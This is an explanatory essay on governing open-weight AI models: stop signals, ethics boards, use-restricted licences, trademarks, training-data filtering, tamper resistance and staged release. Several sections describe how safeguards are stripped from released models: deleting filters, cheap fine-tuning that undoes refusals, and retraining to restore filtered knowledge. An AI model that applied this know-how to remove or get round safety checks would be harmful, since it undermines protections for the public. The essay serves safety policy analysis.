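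### When 95% is enough

Suppose Marten's assistant has 100,000 installations and a dangerous fault prompts a stop order. If the operators of 95,000 comply, which is optimistic by OpenClaw's standard, the other 5,000 installations keep running.

If the fault deletes the operator's files on one installation in 1,000 each month, the stop cuts the expected number of victims from 100 a month to five, which most people would call a success. The stop is much less successful if criminals can use the fault to hijack installations and flood websites with traffic, because a gang that needs 2,000 machines can still find them among the 5,000 still running.

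For some disasters, such as the release of a dangerous pathogen, a single case is enough. Let q be the chance that any one installation contributes to such a disaster, and n the number still running. If the installations are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Chance per installation, q | With 100,000 running | With 5,000 running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
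| 1 in 100,000 | 63% | 4.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 39% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 99.3% |

Compliance of 95% removes most of the risk in the first row but almost none in the last. If q is 1 in 10,000, Marten would have to cut the number of running installations to about 100 to bring the risk below 1%, which means 99.9% compliance.

The table also assumes that the people who ignore the order are no more dangerous than those who follow it. As with Marten's filter, this assumption is reasonable for accidents but not for deliberate misuse.

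### A stop in the wrong hands

Marten's signing keys are worth stealing because whoever holds them can send a signal that halts 95,000 installations. A thief could shut down a competitor's business, or threaten to do so unless it paid. A government could order the officers to stop the assistant during a protest. The officers could also misuse the power themselves.

Requiring several signatures makes it much harder for a thief to order a stop. Suppose each of the five officers has a 5% chance of having his key stolen in a given year. If one key is enough to order a stop, the chance that a thief can do so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If three keys are required, the chance is about 0.1%. However, requiring more keys slows the response. If each officer has an 80% chance of being reachable within an hour of an emergency, at least one is almost always reachable, but at least three are reachable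 only 94% of the time. The officers must also store their keys separately, since a thief could steal all five from a shared server in one break-in.

Separate keys would also have solved two of Bitcoin's problems by letting the project cancel the key of anyone who left and see who had signed each alert. Separate keys offer much less protection against a government or an owner who can pressure every officer.

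Marten could also limit what a stolen order can do. An order to turn off one faulty feature for 48 hours, with a public explanation and a warning on the user's screen, would contain many accidents but be of little use for extortion. It would also cause less trouble if the officers were wrong. Operators would be more willing to keep a receiver that accepted only such orders than one that could shut down their systems indefinitely.

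A permanent stop is easier to justify on Marten's hosted service, where customers already depend on the company and the order reaches all of them. On self-hosted copies, it would give whoever held the keys power over the operators who cooperate, but would not affect those who had removed the receiver.

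## Ethics boards, foundations and licence conditions

Marten's security officers cannot stop a self-hosted copy after its operator has removed the receiver. An ethics board could act sooner by refusing to publish the weights until it was satisfied they were safe, so outsiders would have nothing to copy before then. But a board can refuse only if the project has given it control over something required for the release.

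### What a board can control

| Power | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to publish | Can keep a model private or demand more tests | Can hold back the next version |
| Repository access | Can decide who may publish | Controls the official version only |
| Money | Can refuse to pay for training | Can pay for fixes, or stop paying |
| Staff | Can assign people to safety testing | Can assign people to repairs |
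| Licence terms | Can set any conditions | Can change them for later versions only |
| Name | Can choose and register it | Can deny it to forks |

A fork has its own money, staff and repository, so after release the original project can constrain it only through the licence terms and the project's name. Enforcing either depends on somebody being willing to go to court.

Suppose Marten's next model has a 5% chance of containing a fault that would cause $10 million of accidental damage, and a month of extra testing would find such a fault half the time. The tests would prevent 0.05 × 0.5 × $10 million, or $250,000, of damage on average. The board should insist on them if the delay costs less than that. If Marten ran the same tests after release, and 60% of users installed the fix, the tests would prevent at most $150,000 of damage on average. Before release, a board can also order changes that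 are hard to make later, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data.

A board can lose its say over whether to release a model if the model leaks, as happened when Stable Diffusion reached 4chan before its official release. Ordinary open-source practice can also bypass a board, because many projects write their code in public and anyone can copy a new feature before the board has looked at it. Weights are easier to hold back, because a developer usually trains them on its own computers and publishes them afterwards.

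The board also needs a formal right to refuse a release, because if it could only write reports, the maintainers could ignore them and publish anyway. Yehudi, Bennett and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical considerations for your open source governance*, argue that a project's ethics have no effect until it writes them down and builds them into the way it makes decisions. They also warn that existing governance models may contain no ethical framework. Marten could give the board this right by requiring two signatures on every official release, one from the maintainers and one from the board.

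### The OpenClaw Foundation

The OpenClaw project, which develops a self-hosted AI assistant, announced a foundation in July 2026 and describes it as a 501(c)(3), a US non-profit charity. The foundation aims to keep the software open, independent and under the permissive MIT licence, and to pay people to maintain it. It began with six engineers and four operations staff.

The University of Michigan is the OpenClaw Foundation's largest donor. Other major donors include OpenAI, Offline Holdings and Lobster Computer Company, and Red Hat became a sponsor in September (Watt, 2026, *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*). Robertson (2026), in *How many open source board seats can sponsorship buy?*, found that two of nine open-source foundations give sponsors board seats by rule. OpenClaw thanks its donors in its announcement but does not say whether any of them gets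 a board seat.

The foundation has convened four councils, on agent identity, agent profiles, evals (tests of what a system does) and enterprise deployment. None is an ethics board, though the evals council could take up safety questions. The announcement doesn't describe any group that could block a release. Peter Steinberger, who started the project, "keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones." The foundation is not known to have stopped a release he wanted.

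Steinberger now leads a team at OpenAI that improves the product. OpenAI has promised to keep OpenClaw open and independent, and the MIT licence gives some support to that promise because other developers could fork the code if OpenAI broke its promise. But the licence doesn't make Steinberger or OpenAI listen to a safety objection. One advantage of Steinberger's authority is that he can approve a fix in an emergency without waiting for a committee.

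The foundation also promises users "your agent, your machine, your rules." This suits a person who wants to decide which files an assistant may open, because that person bears most of the risk. It is less reassuring to people who receive the assistant's e-mails, or whose private messages are in its owner's inbox. The promise would also make it awkward for the foundation to impose a safety rule on self-hosted copies, even if it had the technical means.

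### The Agentic AI Foundation and BigScience

The Agentic AI Foundation has more formal backing than OpenClaw's foundation but no more power over ethics. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI founded it in December 2025 as a directed fund of the Linux Foundation, meaning money set aside for particular projects. It began with three projects (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025): the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to tools and data; goose, a program for running AI agents; and AGENTS.md, a standard file for giving coding agents instructions about a project.

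Eight companies are platinum members, the highest tier. They include Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business as well as the three founders. The foundation promises neutrality and transparency, but its announcement mentions neither an ethics board nor a veto over releases, and the foundation is not known to have blocked a release. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) assured developers that MCP's governance would not change and that its maintainers would stay in charge.

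Neutrality helps rival companies share a standard, since none of them wants a competitor to control it. But it is a poor basis for an ethics veto, because the members would first have to agree on what is unethical. Even if they did, and refused to publish a new version of the standard, everyone would still be free to use the old one.

BigScience, the international research collaboration that trained the 176-billion-parameter language model BLOOM, had a working group on ethical and legal questions. Its members adopted an Ethical Charter before the model's release. The collaboration based BLOOM's licence partly on that charter and partly on the model's documented limitations (BigScience, 2022). In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, BigScience member yjernite describes the licence as the product of several conversations among participants about how to combine openness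 with responsibility.

It is unclear whether BigScience's ethics group could have stopped the release of BLOOM, and the group is not known to have stopped any release. Its lasting influence came through the licence, which still applies to copies of BLOOM after the collaboration finished its work. The licence forbids certain uses, although BigScience wrote that it did not aim to impose its values on users.

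### How a use-restricted licence works

A use-restricted licence lets people copy and change a model but forbids listed uses. The best-known family is the Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL, which a volunteer group began promoting in 2019. BLOOM uses a RAIL licence. Meta's Llama models have their own, similar terms.

| Element | BLOOM | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | A list attached to the licence | A separate policy that the licence requires users to follow |
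| Passing the limits on | Distributors must require their users to comply | Distributors must keep a notice that names the licence |
| Termination | Copyright permission is "irrevocable" | Meta may end it after a breach |
| Who can sue | Unclear | Meta, as the licensor |

BLOOM's licence forbids, among other uses, harassment and publishing machine-written text without disclosing that a machine wrote it. A researcher with a harmless purpose soon told BigScience that the disclosure rule would affect the whole field of linguistic steganography, which hides messages inside ordinary-looking text. A disclosure on every message would make the text stand out.

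Lists of forbidden uses also leave gaps. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, studied 308 licences made with an online generator. The generator put ten prohibitions in every licence, including one on weapons and warfare, and offered 15 more. Only 19% of the licences prohibited malicious software, the use that Marten's members worry about most.

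The duty to pass on the limits is meant to keep them in force when somebody alters the model. A company that fine-tunes BLOOM may add its own terms, but it must hold its users to the original restrictions. Meta requires Llama distributors to keep a notice with every copy, and users agree under its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* not to "allow others to use" the model for forbidden purposes.

The two sets of terms differ most on termination. *Llama 授權協議分析*, a bilingual summary of Llama's terms, explains that Meta may end the agreement if a user breaks any part of it, and that the user must then delete the model. BLOOM's licence expressly ends a user's rights only if the user sues over patents, and then it ends only the patent rights. BigScience reserved the right to restrict forbidden uses "remotely or otherwise", but downloaded weights have no mechanism for receiving a remote command.

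Even a clear termination clause leaves the user's copy in place and only changes what a court might do if the owner finds the user, proves the breach and sues.

### Who can sue

Suppose Marten publishes a model under a RAIL licence, a company improves it, and one of the company's customers uses the improved version for fraud. Marten, the company and the victim might all want to sue. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Mitchell (2023) examined this kind of case under OpenRAIL-M, a general version of BLOOM's licence, and could not tell which of them would have the right to sue.

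OpenRAIL-M requires each distributor to include the restrictions as "an enforceable provision" in its own agreements. Mitchell points out that this obliges the distributor to make the rule enforceable but perhaps not to enforce it. By default, the parties to a contract can sue for breach, and a copyright owner can sue for infringement. A victim is normally neither, and would have to persuade a court that the contract was meant to benefit people like them. When Mitchell wrote, the non-profit Software Freedom Conservancy was making a related argument against the television maker Vizio, claiming that it could enforce a software licence as a buyer of the televisions.

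A licence can strengthen the owner's case by making permission to copy conditional on obeying its restrictions. BigCode, a project that built models for writing code, did this in its OpenRAIL-M licence. In American law, a user who breaks such a condition may be infringing copyright, and the owner can bring that claim even against someone who never agreed to a contract. If the restriction is only a promise, the owner can usually sue only the people who made that promise. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects model weights, because a computer calculates them during training.

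Mitchell writes that a stronger licence could require distributors to enforce the restrictions and report suspected breaches to the original developer, and could state that victims may sue. He also accepts that a credible legal threat deters some people without a lawsuit, as long as they can be found and have something to lose.

By his reasoning, a company that would gain $10,000 from a forbidden use and lose $500,000 in a lawsuit should hold back if it thinks the chance of losing such a case is above 2%. An anonymous fraudster with no assets a court could seize has little reason to hold back, whatever the odds. The licence therefore has the most influence on companies with lawyers, which are seldom the targets of a malware rule.

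### Whether the restrictions survive copying

Use-restricted licences are common. McDuff and colleagues examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face and found that almost 650,000 had a licence. Of the licensed models, 12.1% had use restrictions and 61.5% had ordinary open-source licences.

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced what happens to licence terms when programmers build software with a model. They collected licence information for 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models, then searched GitHub for programs that used any of 9,112 popular models. They used software to check that each program ran the model and did not just mention it in a comment, which left 136,375 repositories.

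Researchers could classify the licences for 362,424 links between a model and a program, and they judged that 35.5% of these links broke the model's terms. In nearly 85% of those conflicts, the program used a model with an AI-specific licence but carried only a permissive licence such as MIT. Just 0.4% of the programs kept the AI-specific terms.

The 35.5% figure depends heavily on how one reads the licences. When Jewitt and colleagues applied two older sets of compatibility rules to the same links, they found conflicts in only 1.1% and 3.2%. They argue that those rules miss the conflicts because they were designed for ordinary software and don't cover restrictions on use. Without the dominant pattern, the 35.5% would fall to about 5%.

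Some of the programs in that pattern may also comply with model licences better than they appear to. A programmer can lawfully put their own code under the MIT licence while the model keeps its original terms. Jewitt and colleagues reply that AI licences commonly require the program to include those terms as well. But many programs contain no weights and download them from Hugging Face when they first run. It is arguable whether such programs must pass on the terms, and their users can still find the licence on the model's page.

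*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, found a similar loss in a different sample. It followed 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to a program. AI-specific licences survived the step from model to program 4.2% of the time. Of the 321 programs with a known licence that used BigCode's StarCoder model, 314 dropped its terms. Strict sharing licences such as the GPL survived the same step 39% of the time, perhaps because programmers have decades of practice with them and tools that check for them.

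Licence terms also disappear when people alter one model to make another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models on Hugging Face, found that derivatives of models under Google's Gemma licence often carried a different licence, usually Apache 2.0 or MIT, which forbid no uses. Someone who relabels a model can't grant rights they don't have, so the original limits may still apply in law, but the next user has no reason to suspect they exist.

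All of these studies measured licence labels rather than how people used the software. The presence or absence of licence text does not show whether a program is used harmfully, since a fraudster may keep every notice in place. McDuff and colleagues call the tools for detecting forbidden uses "severely lacking", and Meta gives the public an e-mail address for reporting breaches of Llama's policy.

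### When someone breaks the terms openly

In June 2024, Chinese researchers, some with ties to the People's Liberation Army, published a paper about ChatBIT, a chatbot for military work. The Decoder reports that they fine-tuned a Llama model on 100,000 military conversations. Meta's policy banned military use, and this violation was unusually easy to detect because the researchers had described it in print.

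Meta told Reuters that any use by the Chinese military was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy," according to Xataka On's *China Is Using Meta's AI Technology for Military Purposes*. Meta could not take the model back, and there is no known lawsuit over ChatBIT. Shortly afterwards, Meta offered Llama to American agencies and defence contractors for national security work, as TechRadar reports. A company can waive its licence restrictions for users it favours, so a ban in its terms lasts only as long as the company wants it to.

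McDuff and colleagues noted in 2025 that courts had not tested licence clauses that ban harmful uses of AI models, and no public ruling appears to have changed that. The closest precedents come from ordinary software. The Software Freedom Conservancy describes a suit by the database company Neo4j against a former partner, mostly over trademarks but also over a commercial restriction that Neo4j had added to an open-source licence. The two businesses knew each other, and their dispute concerned sales rather than safety.

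### The objection to restricting use

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) refuses to call Llama open source because its terms break the Open Source Definition's rules against excluding people and fields of use. OSI's *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* argues that developers should be able to decide how to use a technology without asking anyone, and that nobody can know in advance which uses will matter. The steganography researcher is a good example of someone a rule's drafters had not thought of.

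OSI also objects to limits that have little to do with safety. Its *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* criticises newer terms for excluding people in the European Union without explanation. The Free Software Foundation went further in April 2026, when its licensing manager called RAIL licences "nonfree and unethical," according to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*.

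McDuff and colleagues, who include designers of the RAIL licences, agree that restrictions on use contradict the freedoms of free software, but defend the restrictions as a response to negligent and malicious uses of AI. Supporters also argue that without use restrictions, a developer worried about misuse would have to choose between releasing a model with no conditions and not releasing it at all. Some developers seem undecided. DeepSeek, for example, restricted use of its V3 model, then released R1 under the MIT licence.

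The compliance figures support OSI's position more than RAIL's. A careful company may give up a harmless project because of the restrictions, while a criminal will ignore them. RAIL's supporters can answer that careful companies also do harm, for instance by using a model to screen job applicants unfairly, and that a clear rule might stop them. That is a reasonable case for restricting some commercial uses, but such restrictions do little against malicious software. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) similarly concludes that RAIL licences can express a developer's expectations but need wider oversight to control harm.

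If Marten adopted such a licence now, anyone who disliked it could fork the last unrestricted release, as happened with Elasticsearch, Terraform and Redis.

### Denying a fork the name

A trademark lets its owner stop others from using a name or logo in a way that confuses the public. Open-source licences usually leave this right with the project, so the project can still enforce it against forks after releasing the code.

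In 2006 Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, told Debian that it could use the Firefox name only with the official logo and only if Mozilla approved its changes to the code. The logo's terms did not meet Debian's standards for free software, and Debian wanted to make its own security fixes. It renamed the browser Iceweasel and distributed nearly the same code under that name until the two sides settled their differences in 2016. Mozilla could control the use of its trademark, but it could not stop Debian from distributing a modified version of the code.

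A trademark claim can also force the original project to change its name. OpenClaw was called Clawdbot until January 2026, when Anthropic objected that the name was too close to Claude, its AI model. Steinberger renamed the project Moltbot and, within days, OpenClaw. The assistant worked as before, and copies that nobody updated kept the old names.

ZeroClaw, another open-source project, uses its trademark against a specific fork. ZeroClaw Labs' *ZeroClaw Trademark Policy* (2026) identifies one repository as the only official source and lists a copy by another group as unauthorised. The code is under the MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, so the other group may copy and change all of it, but it may not call the result ZeroClaw or imply that the original developers approve of it.

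An unregistered name is harder to defend. The Software Freedom Conservancy notes that OSI failed to pursue a trademark on "open source" in its early days, so OSI cannot stop Meta from using the term for Llama and can only complain publicly.

Meta takes the opposite approach to ZeroClaw on naming. Its *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* requires people who build and distribute a new model with Llama to put "Llama" at the beginning of its name. This makes the model's origin easy to trace, but a version with its refusals removed is also required to carry Meta's brand.

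Marten would probably prefer to keep its name off such copies, and a trademark would help. People looking for the official assistant would then be less likely to install a stripped one by mistake. The trademark would hardly affect people who want an assistant that never refuses, because they search for words like "uncensored" and don't need Marten's name as a guarantee of quality.

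## Safeguards built into the model itself

A trademark controls a copy's name and a licence controls its lawful uses, but someone who ignores both still has the whole model. A developer's best chance to affect every copy is before release, when it chooses what the model will learn. If the model never learns a dangerous subject, its copies will lack that knowledge too, unless someone teaches it to them.

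### Filters, refusals and missing knowledge

Suppose Marten wants to stop its assistant from helping anyone make a biological weapon. Marten can put a filter in front of the model to block such requests, or train the model to refuse them. It can also remove documents on the subject from the training data so that the model doesn't learn about it.

Users of Stable Diffusion found that deleting its filter left the model intact. Removing a trained refusal takes some retraining, but the knowledge behind it is still in the weights, so an attacker only has to get the model to answer. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites research in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, compromised a model's safety training. *Deep Ignorance*, an article from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, argues that refusals and input filters can plausibly work only when people use the model through a service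 that its developer monitors.

Adding knowledge that a model lacks is harder than removing its refusals, because the attacker needs accurate material on the subject and enough further training for the model to absorb it.

### Removing biology from the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch to test this approach. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, or weights, which is small by current standards, and learned from 550 billion tokens, or fragments of text. They trained one model on all the data and the others on versions with documents about potentially dangerous biology removed.

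To find those documents, the researchers had an existing AI model extract key terms from 24,453 texts on the subject. Software then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. The strictest filter discarded all the flagged documents, which were 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage.

A less strict version used the same rule in the main stage but added a second check in the final stage, where a small AI model reviewed the flagged documents and kept harmless ones, such as advice to cover a cough to avoid spreading pathogens. This reduced the share removed in the final stage to 4.96%. The second check used about 0.83% as much computation as training the language model.

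The researchers tested the filtered models with questions about biology that is harmless in itself but close to weapons work. The original multiple-choice test was easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scored 46%. So they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version in which the model could not compare the answers. The filtered models scored about the same as chance on that version. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities in tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

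They then simulated an attack by retraining the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the missing biology, in 10,000 steps (a step is one round of adjustments to the weights). The models' scores rose but stayed well below the unfiltered model's. Attackers had usually undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, which matters because companies often retrain models for reasons unrelated to misuse.

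Filtering was much less effective when the prompt supplied the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. An additional safeguard, applied after the main training, made the models worse at using supplied facts, but no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the text.

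Teaching the models false biology gave no clear advantage over filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions.

### How much protection filtering buys

In the conference version of the paper, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that 10,000 steps "is not a very large amount" of retraining. The attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, which would cost about $136 if each rented for $4 an hour. The researchers expect the training material to be a larger obstacle, because the research datasets and tests they drew on had cost more than $200,000 to make.

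If an attacker had to spend $50,000 on experts and material to restore what a filter removed, the expense would deter most individuals, but not a government or a rich criminal group. Filtering therefore protects best against amateurs. That protection lasts only until somebody shares a retrained copy, which others can use without paying to retrain it, just as they can use a shared copy whose refusals have been removed.

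When the study appeared, Casper, one of the researchers, said in a University of Oxford announcement that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts." But by autumn 2026, another of the researchers, O'Brien (2026), worried that the paper had been "too rosy" and said that filtering alone was not enough for open-weight models.

In 2025, O'Brien thought that facts supplied in the prompt mattered little, because anyone able to find the right papers could read them without a model. He has since changed his mind, as AI agents have weakened that argument. He points out that he can write code himself but still gains a great deal from agents that run his experiments around the clock. A model that can work with supplied facts could likewise help somebody who already has them.

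Another problem, raised by a reader of O'Brien's posts, is that a capable model might work out the missing facts from general science. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove so much chemistry, physics or reasoning ability that the model would be of little use. Experiments on models with 6.9 billion parameters can't show how serious this problem is, because much larger models reason far better.

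### Where filtering has done less

Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found one form of filtering ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Anthropic, however, got results similar to those in *Deep Ignorance*, and O'Brien finds the two companies' results hard to reconcile. Developers seldom publish how much data they removed or how they chose it, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filtered too little or the method works less well on stronger models. Casper and colleagues note that larger models may need more extensive filtering because they learn more from each example.

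Filtering training data also works better for facts than for attitudes. Two other research groups removed toxic and other harmful text from training data, then trained the models to behave safely. Some of these models were easier to manipulate than models that had seen the harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because insulting people or trying to help a criminal takes no precise knowledge, so a model can pick up such behaviour from almost any text. Examples of the behaviour may also help the model learn what to avoid. Laboratory techniques, by contrast, appear in relatively few documents, so removing those documents has more effect. If this is right, Marten could use filtering to keep a model from learning virology, but not to give it a lasting refusal to help fraudsters.

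Computer security is harder still to filter, because finding a flaw in a program is the first step towards both fixing and exploiting it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot removed security-related material from the training text and from the tasks the model practised on, but kept general programming.

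The filtered model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The filtered model still beat the company's previous model. O'Brien called the results "pretty weak".

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, later ran Kimi K3.1 Pro on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it matched a closed model that Anthropic had released in June. Neither model completed the hardest range, but no open-weight model had reached that level before. Moonshot's filtering probably weakened the model's hacking ability, but the model's general progress more than made up for the loss. Marten would face the same difficulty, since its assistant has to be good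 at programming.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also try to make dangerous knowledge hard to recover after a model has learned it. Circuit breaking trains the model so that its internal processing becomes scrambled when a dangerous subject comes up but works as before on other subjects. Other methods simulate attacks during training so that the model keeps its safeguards when somebody alters it.

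These methods have held up worse in independent tests than in their inventors' own. According to Casper and colleagues, papers on new defences often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. When other researchers attacked the models, even the best defences lasted only several hundred training steps. A step can use many examples, so the gap is smaller than it looks, but an attack of several hundred steps is still short and cheap. The defences that lasted longer tended to reduce the model's knowledge or fluency.

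One reason is that developers prepare a model for only a few kinds of attack, and an attacker can choose another. Some defences fail even without an attacker. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working when O'Brien and colleagues retrained the protected models on Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking and filtering together resisted a wider range of attacks than either did alone.

As of July 2026, the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls data filtering "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release" (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). It says researchers still need to develop reliable methods for making models unlearn dangerous abilities. O'Brien thinks developing these methods will take new science, not just more of the known techniques, and that companies releasing open weights have barely begun to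 invest even in filtering.

### Testing the model an attacker would have

No safeguard reliably survives tampering, so a developer needs to know what its model can do without safeguards. In worst-case testing, a developer's staff or outside experts alter the model as a hostile user might, then measure how dangerous it has become. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test.

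Test results depend on how hard the testers try. A team with a small budget may miss an ability that a determined attacker would find, and most tests cover retraining but not other alterations, such as merging two models. A standard for publishing a model therefore has to specify the attacker's budget as well as the acceptable result.

A board or a vote could set that standard for Marten. Suppose testers give several versions of its next model a set of computer attacks to carry out, with these invented results:

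| Version tested | Attacks completed |
|---|---|
| Marten's model as it would be released | 3% |
| The same model with its refusals removed | 40% |
| The same model after $50,000 of hostile retraining | 48% |
| The best altered model already available to the public | 45% |

If the rule requires the release version to complete fewer than 10% of the attacks, the model passes easily, but attackers won't use that version. The model fails if the rule sets a ceiling of 30% after hostile retraining, and passes if the rule allows up to five percentage points more than the public can already get. Marten's members should choose the rule before they see the results, because afterwards everyone will know which rule permits the release.

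The stricter rules have drawbacks. A fixed ceiling may keep Marten's model private while a rival publishes a more dangerous one. A relative rule lets the danger rise in small steps, since five releases that each add five points would take the public from 45% to 70%.

Moonshot said of Kimi K3.1 Pro that it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This limit is relative to what other models can do. If closed models count towards that frontier, the limit rises whenever a closed developer releases something stronger, even though closed developers can monitor their models and withdraw them. A model could then satisfy the rule and still be the best hacking tool that anyone can download.

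### Releasing in stages

Because tests miss dangers nobody thought of, a developer can also release a model in stages. It can give access first to a small group, then to the public through a hosted service, and publish the weights last. Casper and colleagues mention another possible step, letting customers retrain the model on the developer's computers so that the developer can see what they try to turn it into.

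Some proposals would let people run part of a model themselves while the developer keeps a few layers on its own servers. The two parts would have to exchange data constantly, which slows the model down, and attackers can often reconstruct a small missing part. Developers could also publish an encrypted model that works only with their help, but current methods are practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than even the 6.9 billion in the filtering experiments.

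Moonshot released an earlier model, Kimi K3, in two stages. The hosted version opened on 16 July 2026, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) promised the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assessed the model's hacking ability while the weights were still unreleased, according to their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). But Moonshot had announced the date in advance, and said it was using the interval to settle technical details with the companies that would run the model.

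For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the company again planned to leave 11 days between the announcement and the release of the weights, from 24 October to 4 November. UK AISI published its findings on that model on 8 December, about five weeks after the planned release date. A pause like this improves safety only if a bad result can stop the next stage. Marten could ensure this by not announcing a release date for the weights, and by requiring its board to confirm that the test results meet the members' standard before anyone publishes the weights.

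*Beyond the Binary* recommends tying each level of access to demonstrated safety in this way. It also notes that the industry has no common standard for when to publish weights, so each developer sets its own.

### What restraint costs

A model that knows no virology is less useful to someone developing a vaccine, and crude filters also discard many harmless documents. The researcher can recover some of the lost usefulness by putting the relevant papers into the prompt, though attackers can get around a filter the same way. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer of a hosted service could give only trusted users access to a database of the missing material. A developer cannot be selective like this with published weights.

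In some areas, filtering training data removes almost nothing useful to honest users. Bengio and colleagues recommend shared filters to remove child sexual abuse material from training data, and say the science for preventing image-based abuse is comparatively mature. They think the main obstacles are getting developers to adopt common standards and making safeguards harder to remove.

Filtering does more harm in computer security. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A filter that makes a model worse at finding flaws also makes it less useful to these organisations. A large bank can pay for a strong closed model instead, but a small hospital that keeps its data on its own computers may depend on an open one.

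Withholding weights altogether has wider effects. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a count of only 39 countries with public cloud data centres, 30 of which offered the processors AI needs. Elsewhere, downloading a model someone else trained is often the only practical way to run one locally. The paper warns that restrictions without a supervised alternative would push people towards unsupervised suppliers. This is a stronger argument against keeping models closed than against filtering them, because people can still download and adapt a filtered model.

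The hardest objection is that rivals may not show the same restraint. *Beyond the Binary* points out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. If an equally capable model without Marten's limits is already available, attackers will use that one, and Marten's filtering will mostly inconvenience its own users. Restraint matters much more for the developer of the strongest open model, because attackers have nothing as good to download until a rival catches up. In the meantime, the developer could let software makers use the unreleased model to find and fix flaws in their products.

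## Hosting sites, payment firms and the law

A developer cannot recall a published model, but most people get altered copies from a website rather than directly from whoever altered them. They often run these copies on rented computers and sometimes pay for them. The companies that host the copies, rent out the computers and process the payments can refuse service, and a government can order them to refuse.

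### From upload to use

Suppose a programmer removes the refusals from Marten's model and publishes the result as Marten Unbound. He puts the weights on Hugging Face and a program for running them on GitHub. Somebody else builds a phone app around the model and charges for it. At least five kinds of company can intervene between the upload and a user's request.

| Company | What it can do | What users can do instead |
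|---|---|---|
| Model repository | Delete the weights | Use another site, or share files directly |
| Code host | Delete the program | Move to another code host |
| Search engine or app store | Hide the page or remove the app | Follow a direct link |
| Computing firm | Ban the use and close the account | Rent elsewhere, or run a smaller model at home |
| Payment firm | Stop processing cards | Pay in cryptocurrency, or use a free copy |

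Someone who already has the weights and a strong enough computer doesn't need any of these companies. Everyone else depends on at least one.

Uploaders can also restrict access to their own models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* explains that on Hugging Face they can require people to identify themselves before a download, often only by sharing a username and e-mail address. As with Apertus, anyone who downloads the files can pass them on, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) still counts such requirements as a barrier.

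### Why the largest models need a host

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in fast memory. If it has P billion parameters and each takes up b bits, the weights fill

P × b / 8 gigabytes.

DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters. Even compressed to 4 bits each, they take up about 336 gigabytes, which requires the memory of 14 home graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each, or five data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes each. Renting five of those processors at $4 an hour each costs $20 an hour. Few people would buy such a machine, so most users of the largest open models need a company that owns one.

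Image models are much smaller. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) write in *From Celebrities to Anyone* that SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, requires 8 gigabytes of memory and the video model Wan 2.1 requires 24. They think many users still don't have access to that much.

A company that runs a model for its customers can filter and record their requests, as the original developer could. One that only rents out machines may know little more than who is paying, but it can still ban particular uses. Google, for example, barred people from training deepfake models on Colab, its cloud service for programmers. The Decoder's *Google bans deepfake training in its own cloud service Colab* explains that hobbyists had turned to the cloud because the models they wanted to train needed more memory than ordinary graphics cards had.

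This dependence weakens over time for any given ability. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites Stanford figures showing that the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in under two years. Free programs now run compressed models on home computers, where no company can monitor them. Computing firms therefore have the most influence over the newest and largest models, until smaller ones can do the same work.

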